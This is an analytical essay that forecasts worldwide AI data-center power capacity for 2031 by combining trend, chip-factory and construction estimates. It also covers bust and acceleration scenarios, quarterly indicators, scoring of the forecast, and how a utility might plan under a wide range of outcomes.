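The trend estimate extends recent growth. If each year compute grows 2.5-fold and chips become 40% more efficient, power grows about 1.8-fold a year, from 60 GW to roughly 1,100 GW in five years. If we assume that yearly surprises are typically 30%, then with five years of data and an uncertain starting point, the random-walk formula gives a 90% range of 220 to 5,400 GW.

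The top of that range, 5,400 GW, is absurd because at 60% load it would use about nine-tenths of the electricity that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030.

The factory estimate uses Dylan Patel's figure of about 3.5 EUV machines for each gigawatt of AI chips made in a year. Assuming ASML expands as planned in 2027 and 2028 and then holds its output steady, the world's EUV machines will provide about 3,100 machine-years of work from 2027 through 2031. That is enough to make 880 GW of AI chips if they make nothing else. Adding the roughly 30 GW sold in 2026 gives a ceiling of about 900 GW.

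AI will not get all of that capacity. Enverus, an energy data company, estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of it in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. If we assume that the share averages 40% over the five years, AI capacity will be 380 GW at the end of 2031. Average shares of 20% and 75% give 210 and 690 GW, which can serve as a 90% range.

Enverus also expects AI chip production of 25 GW a year by 2030. Two corrections remove most of the gap between this and the 200 GW a year that Patel thinks the machines could support. Enverus is probably counting chips without overhead, because its figure for 2023 is 1.2 GW, close to the 1.1 GW of rated chip power in Epoch AI's table. Multiplying its 25 GW by 2.5 to include overhead gives 62 GW, and taking 30% of Patel's 200 GW gives 60 GW.

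The construction estimate starts from data center openings. SynMax expects a little over 20 GW of US data centers to open in 2027. Suppose that 22 GW opens in 2027 and 30 GW in 2028, that 85% of it is for AI, and that the United States keeps 72% of the world's AI capacity. The world then adds 26 GW of AI capacity in 2027 and 35 GW in 2028, bringing the total to about 120 GW at the end of 2028.

Few of the sites for later years exist yet, so the estimate uses three assumed paths. If yearly additions fall by half after 2028, capacity reaches about 170 GW in 2031. If they grow 10% a year, it reaches 250 GW, and if they grow 50% a year, it reaches 370 GW. An assumed 90% range of 130 to 480 GW also allows for errors in the count for 2027 and 2028.

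The estimates disagree because they leave out different things. The trend estimate doesn't account for whether anyone can make or power the chips. The factory estimate leaves out power and money, and it assumes that later chips will need as much work from the machines as Nvidia's Rubin. The construction estimate probably misses some sites, as SynMax's earlier list did.

### Combining the estimates

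The ceiling rules out more than half of the trend estimate's outcomes. After removing everything above 900 GW, the remaining outcomes have a median of about 500 GW:

| Estimate | Median | 90% range | Weight (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, without outcomes above the ceiling | 500 GW | 150 to 850 GW | 10% |
| Factories | 380 GW | 210 to 690 GW | 30% |
| Construction | 250 GW | 130 to 480 GW | 60% |

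A careful forecast would give the most weight to construction because power currently looks harder to obtain than chips. It would give the least weight to the trend, which doesn't show what would allow growth to continue.

The combined median is a weighted average of logarithms:

ln(median) = 0.1 × ln(500) + 0.3 × ln(380) + 0.6 × ln(250)

The logarithmic weighted average is about 300 GW and the ordinary one is 314 GW, so the choice of method barely matters here. It would matter more with the original trend figure of 1,100 GW, which would raise the ordinary average to 374 GW but the logarithmic one to only about 330 GW.

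The combined range has to cover both the uncertainty within each estimate and the disagreement between them. Adding those two variances on the logarithmic scale gives a 50% range of 220 to 410 GW and a 90% range of 140 to 650 GW.

Reaching the median would mean adding 240 GW over five years. Patel estimates that a finished data center costs roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, so the total would be $12 trillion, or an average of $2.4 trillion a year, compared with nearly $1 trillion now.

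Published forecasts are another check. Most are for 2030, when capacity on the path to 300 GW would be roughly 240 GW. Converting them to the whole world takes some rough assumptions:

| Forecast | Published figure | Rough world capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity use of AI-focused data centers triples from 2025 to 2030 | 90 GW |
| Ostrovsky | US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade | 140 GW |
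| Structure Research | 150 GW | 150 GW |
| Gartner | AI servers use close to half of data centers' electricity in 2030 | 205 GW |
| AI Futures Project | 300 GW | 300 GW |

Ostrovsky's figure assumes that current growth continues. Europe 2031 reports that in 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast 435 GW for 2030. An earlier draft of the same page gives the group's newer figure of 300 GW, which Europe 2031 extended to about 370 GW for 2031. According to Digitimes, an AMD executive forecast 700 GW by 2030.

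The combined forecast is higher than most of these, partly because it counts every chip at full load, including chips still waiting for power. The IEA's figure is the hardest to reconcile with it. If capacity is already about 60 GW, reaching only 90 GW in 2030 would require adding less than 8 GW a year, about a quarter of what the world added in 2026. Either the IEA's category is much narrower, or its projection implies a sharp slowdown in chip sales.

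### Which input matters most?

Changing one input at a time, while leaving the others alone, shows where better information would help most. All the low and high values are assumed:

| Input | Central value | Low and high values | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of yearly additions after 2028 | 10% a year | −20% and 40% | 260 to 360 GW |
| World additions in 2027 and 2028 | 61 GW | 45 and 90 GW | 265 to 365 GW |
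| AI's average share of EUV capacity | 40% | 25% and 60% | 270 to 340 GW |
| Capacity at the end of 2026 | 60 GW | 45 and 80 GW | 285 to 325 GW |
| Yearly gain in chip efficiency | 40% | 25% and 55% | 300 to 310 GW |

Additions in 2027 and 2028 affect the forecast about as much as growth after 2028, and a forecaster can learn about them much sooner because satellite images and permits already show many of the sites. Chip efficiency hardly affects the forecast. It would change the original trend estimate from about 650 to 1,900 GW, but the ceiling and the low weight remove most of that difference.

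The forecast depends as much on the weights as on any input. Using only the construction estimate would give 250 GW, while weighting all three estimates equally would give about 360 GW.

The table also understates the effect of inputs changing together. A computer can vary them all by drawing thousands of random combinations, as Epoch AI does when it estimates how much of the chip supply each designer uses. But Epoch AI draws each input independently. Doing that for 2031 would make the range too narrow, because a boom could raise several inputs at once.

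### Adding a bust and an acceleration

The combined range applies only if there is neither an investment bust nor a large AI-driven acceleration. Each needs its own probability because either could change growth for several years.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bust that still holds back construction in 2031. The IEA says data center investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so it depends on market sentiment. However, Epoch AI concluded in a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. In the bust scenario, companies complete the 2027 and 2028 projects, add only 10 GW a year afterward and do not replace their oldest chips. Capacity in 2031 is then about 120 GW, with an assumed 90% range of 80 to 180 GW.

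Suppose there is also a 15% chance (assumed) that AI speeds up research and economic growth enough to set off a much larger build-out. Companies would still need factories, which take years to build. If AI's share of EUV capacity averages 60%, capacity reaches about 550 GW, with a 90% range of 350 to 870 GW (assumed). The remaining 65% goes to the combined forecast. Mixing the three gives the final result:

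| | Median | 50% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a bust nor an acceleration | 300 GW | 220 to 410 GW | 140 to 650 GW |
| With both possibilities included | 285 GW | 165 to 445 GW | 100 to 710 GW |

The median barely moves because the possibility of a bust lowers it while the possibility of acceleration raises it. The 90% range widens, with the top going from 4.7 times the bottom to 7.1 times. The median would be about 235 GW with a 35% chance of a bust, or about 330 GW if the chance of acceleration were doubled to 30%.

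### What to check each quarter

A forecaster should decide in advance which news would change the forecast. Otherwise it is easy to explain away bad news or overreact to a headline. The thresholds and changes in this table are all assumed:

| Indicator | Latest reading | Raise the median if | Lower the median if | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging and memory output | Packaging capacity has nearly doubled each year | Both double in a year | Either grows by less than 30% | 10% |
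| Capital spending guidance | About $750 billion for the 14 largest operators in 2026 | Guidance for the next year is up by more than 50% | Guidance is flat or lower | 15% |
| Gas turbine orders | Up 70% in 2025 | Orders grow by another 50% | Orders fall by a quarter | 5% |
| Power of AI sites under construction | No complete worldwide count | It doubles in a year | It stops growing | 15% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | About $1.70 at Anthropic | Above $2 for two quarters | Below $1.20 for two quarters | 10% |

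Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much packaging, memory and advanced logic leading chip designers use each quarter, though its first release stopped at the end of 2025. The memory shortage will probably last through 2027, so weak growth in memory before 2028 would be less surprising than weak growth in 2029.

The spending figure is a BloombergNEF estimate cited in Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Data Centers Are Projected to Consume 3% of Global Electricity*. BloombergNEF found that analysts raised their expectations for these companies significantly between August 2025 and February 2026. Spending can rise because chips cost more, so a forecaster should also check how many gigawatts the money buys.

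Turbine orders change the forecast least because they are only loosely related to AI capacity. Other customers buy turbines too, and the IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030. It finds that reliable on-site plants need to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve, so an order for 10 GW of turbines would support about 6 to 8 GW of data centers.

To follow construction, the forecaster can use Epoch AI's tracker, which covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Its total can jump when Epoch AI adds existing sites, so the forecaster should compare the same sites from one quarter to the next.

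Revenue per dollar of compute shows whether customers are paying for the build-out. For Anthropic, this ratio is third-quarter revenue divided by Epoch AI's estimate of the company's compute spending. A rising ratio is a good sign for future demand, but it can also mean that the company can't get enough chips.

These indicators overlap, so a forecaster should not apply every change in full. One rule, assumed here, is to count the largest change fully and halve the others. If spending guidance turned flat and Anthropic's ratio fell below $1.20, the median would drop by 15% and then by another 5%, from 285 to about 230 GW. The same news should raise the probability of a bust.

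### Scoring the forecast

A score for a range should reward narrowness but punish misses. For a 90% range from L to U, one such rule starts with ln(U ÷ L) and adds a penalty if the outcome x falls outside:

penalty = 20 × ln(L ÷ x) if x is below L, or 20 × ln(x ÷ U) if x is above U

Lower scores are better. If the outcome falls inside the range, the range of 100 to 710 GW scores 1.96, a range of 250 to 330 GW scores 0.28, and the original trend range of 220 to 5,400 GW scores 3.2. But the narrowest range would score 4.7 if the outcome was 200 GW. If the careful forecast does not score better than the simple trend method, the extra work did not improve the forecast.

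Yearly checkpoints allow earlier tests. These values follow a rough path from today's capacity to the 2031 forecast (assumed):

| End of year | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95 GW | 65 to 135 GW |
| 2028 | 135 GW | 80 to 220 GW |
| 2029 | 185 GW | 90 to 350 GW |
| 2030 | 235 GW | 95 to 520 GW |

Hitting all the checkpoints would count for less than making four independent correct forecasts, because capacity at the end of 2027 is also part of the total for 2028. The forecaster should score the original forecast separately from later updates, so that a good update in 2030 doesn't hide a bad forecast from 2026.

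Chip sales will provide another test at the end of 2027. The compute forecast behind *AI 2027* was for 100 million H100-equivalents by then, while 2.5-fold growth from today's level would give about 130 million. If the lower figure proves right, 2027 sales will be only about 1.5 times 2026 sales. One weak quarter would be poor evidence of such a slowdown, because growth may pick up once Nvidia records sales of its new Rubin chips. It had recorded none by July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

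### Planning with a wide range

A planner can prepare for outcomes other than 285 GW. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends looking for choices that work in many possible futures. For example, if seven of nine scenarios require a new power plant, building one may be a safe bet, and the utility can prepare separately for the other two. But counting scenarios works only if they are about equally likely, so it is better to assign each one a probability.

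The planner also has to compare the costs of building too much and too little. If each unused gigawatt costs C₁ and each missing gigawatt costs C₂, the cheapest single choice on average is to build enough for demand to stay within capacity with this probability:

C₂ ÷ (C₁ + C₂)

Planners who agree on a forecast can still build very different amounts if they face different costs for unused capacity and shortages. Suppose a utility expects to serve 1% of the world's AI capacity, and that each unused gigawatt costs $2 billion and each missing one $4 billion. It should build enough to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand, which corresponds to about 380 GW worldwide, or 3.8 GW for the utility. If unused capacity cost three times as much as a shortage, the utility should plan for only the 25th percentile, about 1.65 GW.

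Building in stages can reduce the harm from either mistake. Power plants take longer to build than data centers, so a utility that waits until customers are ready will often be too late. It can instead secure land, permits and grid equipment early and decide later whether to build the plants.

The table compares four plans using the same costs. Demand is 1.2 GW in a bust, 3 GW in the middle case and 5.5 GW in an acceleration, with the same probabilities as before. Under the staged plan, the utility builds 1.2 GW now and prepares for another 4.3 GW at $0.25 billion per gigawatt. It decides in 2028 how much to build and ends up 1 GW short in an acceleration (all assumed):

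| Plan | Bust (20%) | Middle (65%) | Acceleration (15%) | Average cost of the mistake and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1.2 GW | $0 | $7.2 billion | $17.2 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Build 3 GW | $3.6 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Build 5.5 GW | $8.6 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $5.0 billion |
| Build in stages | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

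The staged plan has the lowest average cost, but not by much. If preparation cost more than about $0.38 billion per gigawatt, building 3 GW at once would be cheaper. The staged plan's advantage would also shrink if the later plants took more than three years to build.

Contracts can change the best choice by moving the cost of unused capacity to the customer. For Meta's Hyperion campus, Entergy Louisiana plans three gas units totaling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar power. Xie and colleagues report that Meta has agreed by contract to cover the revenue these plants require. If we assume a similar contract covers three-quarters of the utility's loss on unused capacity, an unused gigawatt would cost the utility only $0.5 billion. Its best single choice would then rise from 3.8 to about 5.9 GW, with no change in the demand forecast.
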